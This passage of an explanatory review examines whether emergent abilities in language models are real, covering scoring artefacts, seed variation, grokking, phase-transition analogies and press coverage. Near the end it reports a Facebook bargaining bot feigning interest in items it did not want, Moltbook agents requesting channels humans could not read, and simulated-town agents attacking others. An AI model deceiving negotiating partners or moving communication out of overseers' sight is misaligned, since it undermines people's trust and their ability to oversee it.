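The p^L formula does not apply to multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to pick a letter. Wei and colleagues had cited jumps on such tests as a reason to think that strict scoring was only a partial explanation. They added that, even for problems with several steps, a jump in the final score doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance.

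Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold. On a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.49 scores nothing, and a model that gives it 0.51 scores full marks. That explains a jump on a single question. But the average score on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions can jump only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

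When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so lower scores are better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, think the smooth curve that Schaeffer and colleagues found using Brier scores is misleading. They compare two imaginary models that ignore the question. One always gives option A a probability of 1, and the other gives each of the four options 0.25. If the right answers are spread evenly, their Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better even though it knows no more about the questions. Du and colleagues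 therefore count only scores below 0.75 as improvement on a four-option test. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the tasks in question. On this reading, the smooth curve mostly shows small models learning to spread their probability across the options.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* had offered similar evidence for smooth progress, since the probability of the right option rose steadily on almost all the BIG-bench tasks it examined. Du and colleagues reply that the probability of the wrong options also rose, and that the two diverged only near the end of training. A model can learn what kind of answer a question calls for before it learns which answer is correct.

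Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues later reached a related conclusion in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tracked scores on individual questions across five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. Their first measure was the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, this measure had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, the share of questions fell to 40 per cent. Converting the result to accuracy reduced the share further, and using the Brier score did not restore it.

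To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a developer would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05, it will now choose the wrong answer, even though it has become better at predicting the right one. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had suggested that continuous metrics would probably make better forecasts. The later work shows that a continuous metric is not enough for multiple-choice tests.

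### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues also have evidence for sudden gains. On four tests, the three models' scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below about 2.2. The tests were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On eight other tests, scores improved from the start.

They repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the right option, and still found the turning point. They proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a loss above some threshold lack it and models with a loss below the threshold have it. Since loss depends on size in a known way, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, which would account for the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected.

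This is strong evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything, but it supports a bend in the curve better than a leap, since Du and colleagues say performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is low enough. The evidence also comes from three training runs. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models too, but those never rose clearly above chance on the four tests. The 2.2 threshold is not universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models with the same prediction error behaved very differently on emergent tasks after the type of data changed.

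### Worked examples in the prompt

Lu and colleagues questioned what the tests were measuring. Many of the scores behind the 2022 claims came from prompts that contained a few solved examples. A model can pick up a task from such examples without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without such examples. The models did little better than guessing, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words.

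Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning explained the apparent abilities, and that training models to follow instructions had not taught them to reason. If they are right about in-context learning, a long list of emergent abilities may be largely one ability that shows up in many tests. That would make the list less impressive, but it wouldn't settle whether that one ability arrives suddenly. Later results count against the claim about reasoning. Berti and colleagues point to models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions, above human experts.

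### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 250 small networks at each size for a counting task and 200 for an addition task. Networks of the same size differed only in the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting values and the order in which it sees its training data. The counting networks learned to count from one number to another using sequences of up to 30 numbers, and were then tested on sequences of 60. The addition networks learned with lengths up to 35 and were tested on lengths of 40.

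At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks doing well on the longer problems and others failing almost completely. With only one network per size, the shape of the curve depends on luck. It looks like a breakthrough if a failure at one size is followed by a success at the next, and smooth if all the networks come from the same cluster. On the counting task, seed 93 produced the most sudden curve and seed 205 the straightest.

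Zhao and colleagues then counted an addition run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 20 per cent. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, apart from one sharp change between two and three layers. The most common result, however, changed abruptly from failure to success. If 30, 45 and 60 per cent of runs succeed at three successive sizes, for example, the most common results are failure, failure and success, in that order. A researcher who trains one model at each size may well see that sequence.

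So the jump is real for a given network, but the odds of getting it change smoothly. The clusters, however, appeared abruptly. The smallest addition networks all failed, and a highly successful group appeared as soon as the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use.) Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were even larger, so the threshold would have looked too high in a single series of models.

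They also checked whether strict scoring had created the clusters. They replaced the count of exact answers with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously as a model improves, and the two clusters remained.

Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took two already trained models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The main text says they repeated this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for some results. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent,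 the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all of them scored roughly 25 per cent or more. The larger model already did so consistently at 10 per cent.

The loss on MMLU questions also showed clusters, and a statistical test on the 10 per cent mixture indicated that the losses were very unlikely to come from a distribution with a single peak. The loss on the training data had one smooth peak. But the ability that separated the groups was modest. Copies in the low group failed to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while those in the high group had relearned the format, and only some also recovered knowledge of the subjects. A jump from 0 to 25 per cent on MMLU can therefore mean that a model has merely learned to reply with a letter.

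In an experiment on grammar, the clusters corresponded to different rules. Small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent on such sentences and some scored zero. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent, which suggests that they did not follow either rule consistently.

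### Jumps during training

Resetting part of a finished model is a rough substitute for training it again. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs with different random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

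In a typical run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous metric, so the scoring rule cannot explain the jump. Baherwani and colleagues found that some attention heads changed at the same moment. These heads had spread their attention almost evenly, and now they picked out the relevant earlier tokens. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the model had been held back by not having learned which tokens to attend to. However, they mostly tracked one example per task, and a score averaged over many examples would rise less sharply if the model learned them at different times.

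Studies of many models at once find little sign of jumps. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of the twelve tests showed a sharp transition with size. This may be because the models came from many families with different data and designs. If each family jumped at a different size, a curve drawn through all of them would still be smooth. Gu and colleagues (2025) compared models under much more uniform conditions. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models began to learn the biographies abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain proportion of biographies in the mixture. Both transitions were visible in the loss.

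### Predicting a jump in advance

A sudden change may be predictable if something measurable comes before it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to notice that a sequence is repeating and continue it. Induction depends on an attention head that forms earlier and looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small networks with identical settings and different seeds, and used the time when this head formed to forecast each network's jump.

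The networks learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The head always formed before the jump, typically 975 steps earlier, and the order in which it formed across networks matched the order of their jumps almost perfectly. A rule based on a drop in training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, by which time the jump was already under way. Behaviour improved slightly before the jump, but this did not help predict when the jump would happen.

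Howe also tested the method for false alarms on networks that were blocked from acquiring induction. It raised none with the original artificial language. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, and the method raised a false alarm for all ten blocked networks. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as in the attention head removed the false alarms.

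The original rule, fixed beforehand, predicted that the jump would fall within a window 300 steps wide. This was correct for 10 out of 10 new networks with a different design and 9 out of 10 with a new language. The rule failed when the training procedure changed, since halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) more than doubled the gap between the warning and the jump. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84 per cent of the way to the jump, and forecasts based on this figure were right for all five networks in another new setting.

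These are the best forecasts of individual jumps so far, but they cover only small networks and an ability whose inner workings researchers already understood. For most abilities on Wei and colleagues' list, nobody knows what to watch for. Published models are also of little use for practising forecasts. The five series of Pythia models that Howe examined all acquired induction after about 2.1 billion tokens, which left no variation to predict. These models do show how abrupt the change can be on a smooth scale. In one model, having seen a random sequence before improved the loss by 0.022 units at one saved stage and by 9.7 at the next.

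### What "mirage" denies

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used "emergent abilities" narrowly, to mean changes in a model's output that are both sharp and unpredictable as scale increases. They argued only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and said explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities. They could not rescore the answers of several models with the best-known jumps, including PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because those models were private.

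"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that a jump in an all-or-nothing score does not establish a jump in the model. It does not deny that large models can do things that small ones cannot. Changing the metric does not change the models' answers, and anyone who needs correct three-digit sums from a GPT-3 model still has to use the largest one.

The best metric depends on what people care about, and the researchers knew of no study of whether human judgement has its own threshold. If people dismiss a model until it is nearly always right, steady improvement will seem sudden to them too.

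## Does the comparison with phase transitions in physics hold?

Physicists use "phase transition" for a particular kind of change and have developed tests for it. A steep rise in AI ability may not be one, even if the rise still appears when ability is measured differently. Some of the physicists' tests also work on neural networks, but they are easiest to understand using a magnet as an example.

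### How a magnet loses its magnetisation

Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny magnet. Neighbouring atoms have less energy when they point the same way, so in a magnetised piece at room temperature most of them are aligned. Heat disrupts this alignment, so as the iron warms, its magnetisation (the average alignment of its atoms) falls slowly, then faster and faster, and reaches zero at about 770 °C.

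Temperature is the control parameter here, which the experimenter changes. Magnetisation is the order parameter, because it is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The critical temperature is 770 °C. The number of atoms stays the same.

Physicists can calculate the fall in magnetisation exactly for a simple model of a flat sheet, in which each atom points either up or down and interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. At 10 per cent below the critical temperature, measured from absolute zero, the sheet keeps 90 per cent of its full magnetisation. At 1 per cent below it keeps 69 per cent, at 0.1 per cent below it keeps 52 per cent, and at the critical temperature it has none. Physicists call this a continuous transition because the magnetisation never jumps, although the curve becomes infinitely steep at the critical temperature. The melting of ice is a first-order transition,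 in which the density jumps and ice and water can exist side by side at the melting point.

Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have either kind. A finite sheet has a finite number of possible arrangements of its atoms, and the probability of each arrangement changes smoothly with temperature. An average over finitely many smooth quantities is also smooth, so the curve for a finite sheet can be steep but cannot have a true jump or corner. A simple formula shows how a jump can appear in the limit:

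1 / (1 + e^(−Nt))

Here N is the number of atoms and t is the distance from the critical value. With 10 atoms, moving t from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the result from 0.27 to 0.73. With 100 atoms, the same move raises it from 0.00005 to 0.99995. With infinitely many atoms, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. Real magnets are finite, but ten grams of iron contain about 10²³ atoms, so the remaining smoothness is far too slight to measure.

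Physicists who simulate small systems on a computer therefore compare several sizes. In a phase transition, the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows and settles on one critical value. In what they call a smooth crossover, it stays rounded however large the system becomes. The jumps in test scores that Wei and colleagues collected fit this scheme poorly:

| | Warming magnet | Jump with model size |
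|---|---|---|
| Control parameter | Temperature | Parameters, data and computation, usually increased together |
| Order parameter | Magnetisation | Test score |
| Size of the system | Number of atoms, which stays fixed | Number of parameters, which also serves as the control parameter |
| Sharper in larger systems? | Yes | A single curve gives no answer |

### Model size in place of temperature

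Havlík objects to the use of model size as the control parameter. He argues that physical transitions need a huge number of interacting parts, but happen because a condition such as temperature passes a critical value, not because somebody adds more parts. He imagines a world in which developers had only built very large models. All the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list would be present from the start, so nobody could define them by their absence in small models, yet they would still have causes.

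A graph of scores against parameters can't show whether a change sharpens with size, because it has only one point for each size. To find out, a researcher needs a whole curve at each size, and so has to vary something other than size.

Havlík's point holds for magnets but not for every transition. Pumping more molecules into a fixed volume can turn a gas into a liquid, and Krakauer and colleagues include the number of components among the possible control parameters. In the random networks that Cheeseman and colleagues studied, the critical quantity was the number of links per node. Density and links per node are ratios, though, so a researcher can hold them fixed while making the system larger. The amount of training text per parameter might serve as a similar control parameter for language models.

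Some recent papers on neural networks separate the control parameter from the size of the network. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) uses noise as the control parameter and measures how accuracy falls as noise increases. Accuracy falls over a narrower range of noise in networks with more units, as the physics would suggest. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) uses the size of each training step as the control parameter, in a network simple enough for exact theory. When a statistic is plotted against step size for several network sizes, the curves cross at a single critical step size. The network also trains successfully under a narrower range of conditions when there is less data.

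A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of the next token is. It enters the formula for that choice just as physical temperature enters the formula for the probability of an arrangement of atoms. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) treats a language model as a kind of magnet and reports one transition as the temperature changes and another as the number of parameters grows. Temperature is a proper control parameter for the first transition, but it affects only how a trained model chooses tokens, not what the model has learned. The second transition is supposed to explain new abilities, but Havlík's objection applies to it too.

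Krakauer and colleagues also object that temperature is a single number, while "scale" can refer to a large body of human writing, billions of parameters that training adjusts in relation to one another, or both. Two models of the same scale can therefore differ in important ways, unlike two pieces of pure iron at the same temperature, and a smaller model can outperform a larger one. For example, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on tasks where the much larger GPT-3 had not.

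### McKenzie's change of mind

Ross McKenzie, a physicist at the University of Queensland who wrote *Emergence*, at first thought that Wei and colleagues had justified the comparison. In an October 2023 blog post, *Emergent abilities in AI*, he called the idea of a phase transition in AI "more than just a physics metaphor" and their paper "concrete and rigorous". Four months later, in *Emergence? in large language models (revised edition)* (2024), he wrote, "I did not do my homework." Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had published their argument about metrics before his first post.

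In a third post, *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), he raised two problems from his own field. One is that discontinuities exist only in infinite systems, and researchers must plot data from finite systems carefully to show a real transition. Finite size does not rule out the comparison, since iron is finite too, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would be a very large system by the standards of a physics simulation. But physicists draw conclusions from finite systems by comparing curves for several system sizes, and Wei and colleagues had no such curves.

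The other problem is the order parameter. In physics, a new state of matter usually comes with a broken symmetry. The laws that govern a magnet's atoms favour neither up nor down, yet below the critical temperature most atoms settle on one of the two. The order parameter is magnetisation, which measures how strongly the atoms align. McKenzie points out that finding the right symmetry and order parameter has often taken brilliant insight, sometimes worth a Nobel Prize. Wei and colleagues did not propose a symmetry that a model breaks when it learns to add.

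McKenzie has not abandoned the comparison altogether. The July 2026 version of his review repeats both problems but keeps the sentence about the comparison being more than a metaphor. He still considers the abilities emergent, which is consistent with his definition of an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack. Such a property need not appear suddenly. He also doesn't find it odd that nobody predicted the abilities, because physicists have found most new states of matter by accident, even though they know far more about their materials than anyone knows about the inside of a language model.

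### New organisation inside the network

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a test score cannot serve as an order parameter because it measures a network's output, not its internal organisation. Krakauer and colleagues also want evidence about internal organisation. They accept that a phase transition can produce an emergent property, provided the system reorganises itself in a way that allows a simpler description.

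They doubt that jumps in scores reveal any such thing. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the result emergent. They also distinguish systems whose order comes from simple, nearly identical parts, such as atoms, from systems that absorb order from their surroundings. Language models are the second type, since training adjusts every parameter to fit text that is already full of structure. Emergence is still possible in such systems, but researchers have to look inside them to establish it.

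This objection does not rule out a reorganisation, and Krakauer and colleagues find two cases fairly persuasive. The first involves double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. Double descent alone is weak evidence of a reorganisation, because ordinary curve-fitting can also produce it. But Guth and Ménard found that in an image-processing network the peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights. In the second case, a language model's loss dropped abruptly when the model acquired an internal representation of grammatical structure.

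Havlík likewise objects that Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability is "too phenomenological", because it leaves out what happens inside the network, but he concludes that neural networks show genuine emergence. Each artificial neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function, so an ability such as translating a sentence belongs to the whole network. Nobody can work out that ability from the separate neurons, because the network is so sensitive to detail. He cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as giving every weight a new random value. People can learn what a network will be able to do only by training it. He compares this with systems that the philosopher Mark Bedau called "weakly emergent", whose behaviour people can derive only by simulation.

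That argument applies equally to GPT-3's gradual improvement at restoring rotated words and its sudden improvement at addition. Because it does not depend on a sudden change, it cannot support the comparison with phase transitions. Havlík also doubts that a detailed account of the neurons could ever explain how a network comes to generalise, though research on grokking gives some reason to disagree.

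### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI, who discovered grokking, gave small networks tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 = 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. A full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The researchers trained each network on some of them and tested it on the rest.

In the best-known run from "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving the others until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The published graph has a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes this rise look much more sudden than it would on a linear axis.

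Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out how a small network does modular addition. It represents each number as an angle and combines the two angles using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where a and b are the numbers and w is a frequency. It then chooses the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) is largest. This mechanism had been growing steadily while the network still failed on new problems. Accuracy shot up when the network lost its memorised answers, under the influence of weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights.

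A few lines of trigonometry describe what thousands of weights do together, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The result also counts against Havlík's pessimism, at least for small networks. But a mechanism that grows gradually does not look much like a phase transition. Researchers who apply the physics have also disagreed about what kind of transition grokking would be. Bi and colleagues list accounts that describe it as first-order, as critical, and as the slow relaxation of a glass.

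Bi and colleagues carried out the most careful test so far. Their control parameter was f, the share of the table used for training. For size they used p, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, and kept the network the same. They rejected the number of parameters as a measure of size because changing it produces a different kind of model. Their order parameter came from the network's internal activity on problems it had not seen:

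m = log(share of variation in the top five directions / share in all the others)

The measure m is zero when the two shares are equal and rises as the activity becomes organised along a few directions. The experiment used 50 networks for each of 10 values of f and each of 13 prime values of p between 53 and 251. As p increased, m rose over a narrower range of f.

They then applied two standard tests from physics. The first uses a quantity called the Binder cumulant,

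U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 networks. U depends on the shape of the spread in their results. Near a critical point that shape should be the same at every size, so curves of U against f should cross there. The curves crossed at about f = 0.39. In a second experiment with primes up to 397 and values of f only 0.01 apart, they crossed at about 0.42, and the crossings lay closer together.

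The second test measures how much the 50 networks differ from one another. In a phase transition, the peak in this variation keeps growing with size, while in a smooth crossover it levels off. Continued growth fitted the data clearly better in both experiments. Bi and colleagues could not determine the type of transition. Results for the two largest primes showed one sign of a first-order transition, but the networks did not separate into two groups, which they should do if two phases coexisted.

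The result is good evidence that the physics applies to one small transformer learning modular arithmetic, because the researchers defined size and order beforehand and said what results would count against them. It does not apply directly to larger language models, since the researchers increased the size of the task, not the network. The transition they found also depends on the amount of data, whereas the rise that gave grokking its name happens over training time.

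Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, use training time in place of temperature. They trained 30 networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, on half of the table for addition modulo 97. Their order parameter was the sum of the squared weights, and weight decay stood in for an external magnetic field. The sum varied most between networks at epoch 118 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Average accuracy on new problems rose fastest at epoch 145, and every network reached 99 per cent between epochs 170 and 182.

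Chen and colleagues then borrowed a method called the renormalisation group. To see how a magnet behaves on larger scales, physicists merge neighbouring atoms into blocks and calculate how strongly the blocks interact. The neurons in a layer have no natural neighbours, so they lined the neurons up by how strongly they interacted and merged adjacent pairs, which reduced 500 neurons to 250 blocks. They used the change in the interactions to derive five critical exponents, which describe how fast various quantities change near a transition. The results were within 1 to 10 per cent of the values they measured directly.

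That agreement is impressive, but the network resembles a magnet only loosely. The sum of squared weights is above zero on both sides of the transition, whereas magnetisation is zero on one side. The closest pairs of neurons in the line interacted only 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest pairs. An experimenter can hold iron at 700 °C for as long as necessary, or cool it again, but a network passes through epoch 118 as it trains. Chen and colleagues call their use of the physical terms an effective description.

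Havlík cites work by Li and colleagues, who found grokking during the initial training of a large language model. The model began to generalise at different times in different subject areas, often well after its training loss had stopped improving. A large model may go through many small transitions without ever changing phase as a whole.

### Induction heads and the first words

Induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, are the best-known example in language models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The researchers measured how much better a model predicts text late in a passage than near the start, where it has little context. This advantage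 was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats after it. A nat is a unit of loss, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high late in the passage as near the start.

The change coincided with the formation of induction heads, so researchers have observed an internal reorganisation as well as an improvement in behaviour. They also know why one layer is not enough, because an induction head uses the output of another head in an earlier layer. The comparison is weaker when it comes to model size. The advantage after the change was about the same in small and large models, and Kendiukhov does not report that the change became sharper as models grew. Howe's experiments also call for caution, because the timing shifted with the learning rate. The number of tokens at which the change happens therefore depends on the training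 procedure and is not a fixed critical point.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it five times on about a million characters of Shakespeare, had it generate text during training, and sorted the output into real and invented words. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics changed together. The average length of real words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, as the model went from writing "y" and sometimes "yo" to writing "you". The variety of invented words peaked and then collapsed.

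They also measured how regularly real words appeared, using the index of dispersion,

D = σ² / μ

where μ is the average number of real words in a stretch of 21 words and σ² is the variance. D is 1 if words occur independently at random and lower if they are more evenly spaced. For real words it started near 1 and ended below it. The training loss showed no sign of any of this.

Hong and Hong take the smooth loss as a sign that the usual measures miss a real transition, but it may equally mean there was no transition. A string of letters counts as a real word only if every letter is right, so the steep rise could come from the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described. Five runs at a single model size cannot separate the two explanations or show whether the change would be sharper in a larger model.

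### Order parameters that proved misleading

Even a measurement from inside a model can mislead. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained models to complete ten sentences in which the right word had a close rival, such as "longing" and "yearning". A model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Their order parameter combined the probabilities that the model gave to words with the similarity of the embeddings. Its main term is

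(p − q)(1 − G²)

where p is the probability of the right word, q is the probability of its rival and G is the similarity of the two. For "longing" and "yearning", G is 0.85, so this term moves only 0.28 as far as the gap between the probabilities.

In some runs the order parameter jumped within a single training step. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni traced the jumps to the last stage of the calculation, which converts the model's internal scores into probabilities and can turn a small change in the scores into a large change in the probabilities. They ruled out a broken symmetry in which the embeddings suddenly rearrange themselves, because the jumps still occurred when they froze the embeddings and trained only a small set of added weights.

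Another reported transition has failed to recur reliably. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues had linked this to a sharp turn in the direction in which the weights were changing. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a turn at about step 200 of the first stage but none in the later stages, even though the model's behaviour recovered quickly when the safe advice began. Much of that recovery was misleading, because the safe answers were longer than the risky ones and the recovery largely disappeared when the lengths were made similar.

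### What a successful comparison would predict

If the comparison held for language models, developers could learn about large models from small ones. They would train models of several small sizes, many times each, and find where the curves crossed. That would give them the critical value for a model they had not yet built, and they could estimate from the rate of sharpening how abrupt its change would be. The results of Bi and colleagues imply a prediction of this kind. If the critical share stays near 0.42, a network learning addition modulo 499 should need about 105,000 of the 249,001 entries in the table. The prediction could fail because, as they acknowledge, a network of fixed size may eventually be too small for the task.

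Developers might also get a warning before a sudden gain. Small differences have large effects near a critical point, so the results of repeated training runs should begin to differ before their average changes much. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, disagreement between networks peaked 27 epochs before accuracy rose fastest. Training a large language model 30 times would be far too expensive, so this would help only if the same warning appeared in small models.

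In physics, very different materials can share the same critical exponents. A fluid at the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, for example, has the same exponents as a simple magnet. In the standard theory that Chen and colleagues use, two numbers determine all the usual exponents, so a few measurements can predict many others. If language models also fell into families with shared exponents, the details of their design would matter less, and a cheap experiment could stand in for an expensive one. Bi and colleagues leave open whether even addition, subtraction and multiplication belong to the same family.

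Researchers can make useful forecasts even without a phase transition. After ruling out the one they had suspected, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni used measurements from five models to predict the critical learning rate of a sixth. When they trained that model at a range of learning rates, the prediction was within 2.1 per cent of the result, though only for the ten sentences they used.

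## How have companies and the press presented emergent behaviour?

Companies and journalists usually call an AI system's behaviour "emergent" when its makers had not planned it. They rarely mention whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, or only above a certain model size. One of the most persistent stories about such behaviour began at Facebook in 2017, five years before Wei and colleagues published their definition.

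### Facebook's negotiating bots

Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but not proper English, and the bots' messages drifted into strings such as "i i can i i i everything else". Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates this as an offer in which one bot takes three items and the other gets the rest. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), an essay about a later story, treats such strings as degenerate messages that happened to score well. Because the researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, they changed the training to keep the messages close to English and carried on.

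The first reports were fairly calm. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) has an alarming title, but it says the bots were not a sign of "an imminent singularity". It also reports that a bot would feign interest in an item it did not need so that it could concede it later. This behaviour has more bearing on whether people can trust such systems than the bots' garbled English does.

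By the end of July, the press was reporting a shutdown. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) lists others, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". Skynet is the hostile computer network in the Terminator films. None of the headlines it lists mentions the feigned interest.

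Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, published a correction on 31 July. He accepted that AI agents inventing a language might "sound alarming/unexpected to people outside the field", as quoted by Netimperative, but explained that researchers had studied this for decades and that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down the AI. Facebook issued no statement, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook "shutting" its AI* (2017). Fact-checkers took up the correction, and Towards Data Science's *The truth behind Facebook AI inventing a new language* notes that The Independent toned down its article.

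In early 2025, two software engineers won a London programming contest with Gibberlink, a mode in which two voice assistants switch from English to a stream of tones once each has identified the other as software. The engineers had programmed the switch themselves, but Newswav's *Video of two AI agents speaking in secret language raises fears* presents Gibberlink as the latest case of AI "evolving beyond human language". It also still repeats the false claim that Facebook "was forced to abandon" its experiment. In Euronews' *Can AI chatbots speak in their own 'secret' language?* (2025), a fact check of videos that imitated Gibberlink, Gibberlink's founder denied that it was a secret language.

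A year later, journalists reported that AI agents on Moltbook, a social network where only bots may post, were asking for private channels that humans could not read. Kahn points out that these agents ran on finished language models, which were no longer learning from rewards as Facebook's bots had been. However, their training data included a great deal of science fiction, many human requests to talk in private, and probably the news coverage of 2017. Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". One researcher traced the three most popular screenshots of these requests. Two led to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

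### A simulated town and its slang

In May 2026 the New York company Emergence AI announced a simulated town in which AI agents could act, talk and vote for weeks. In the first experiment, described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), five copies of the town ran for 15 days with ten agents in each. Four copies each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and could store memories and choose among more than 120 tools. Proposals passed if 70 per cent of the voters at the town hall approved.

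The towns' outcomes ranged from stable government to the loss of every agent. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported the result in Fortune under a headline in which Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". The designers had included "punch" and "intimidate" in the agents' list of available actions, so agents could attack or threaten others by choosing a listed action. Each model also had only one town. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, identical networks succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, which is a good reason not to judge a model's character from one run.

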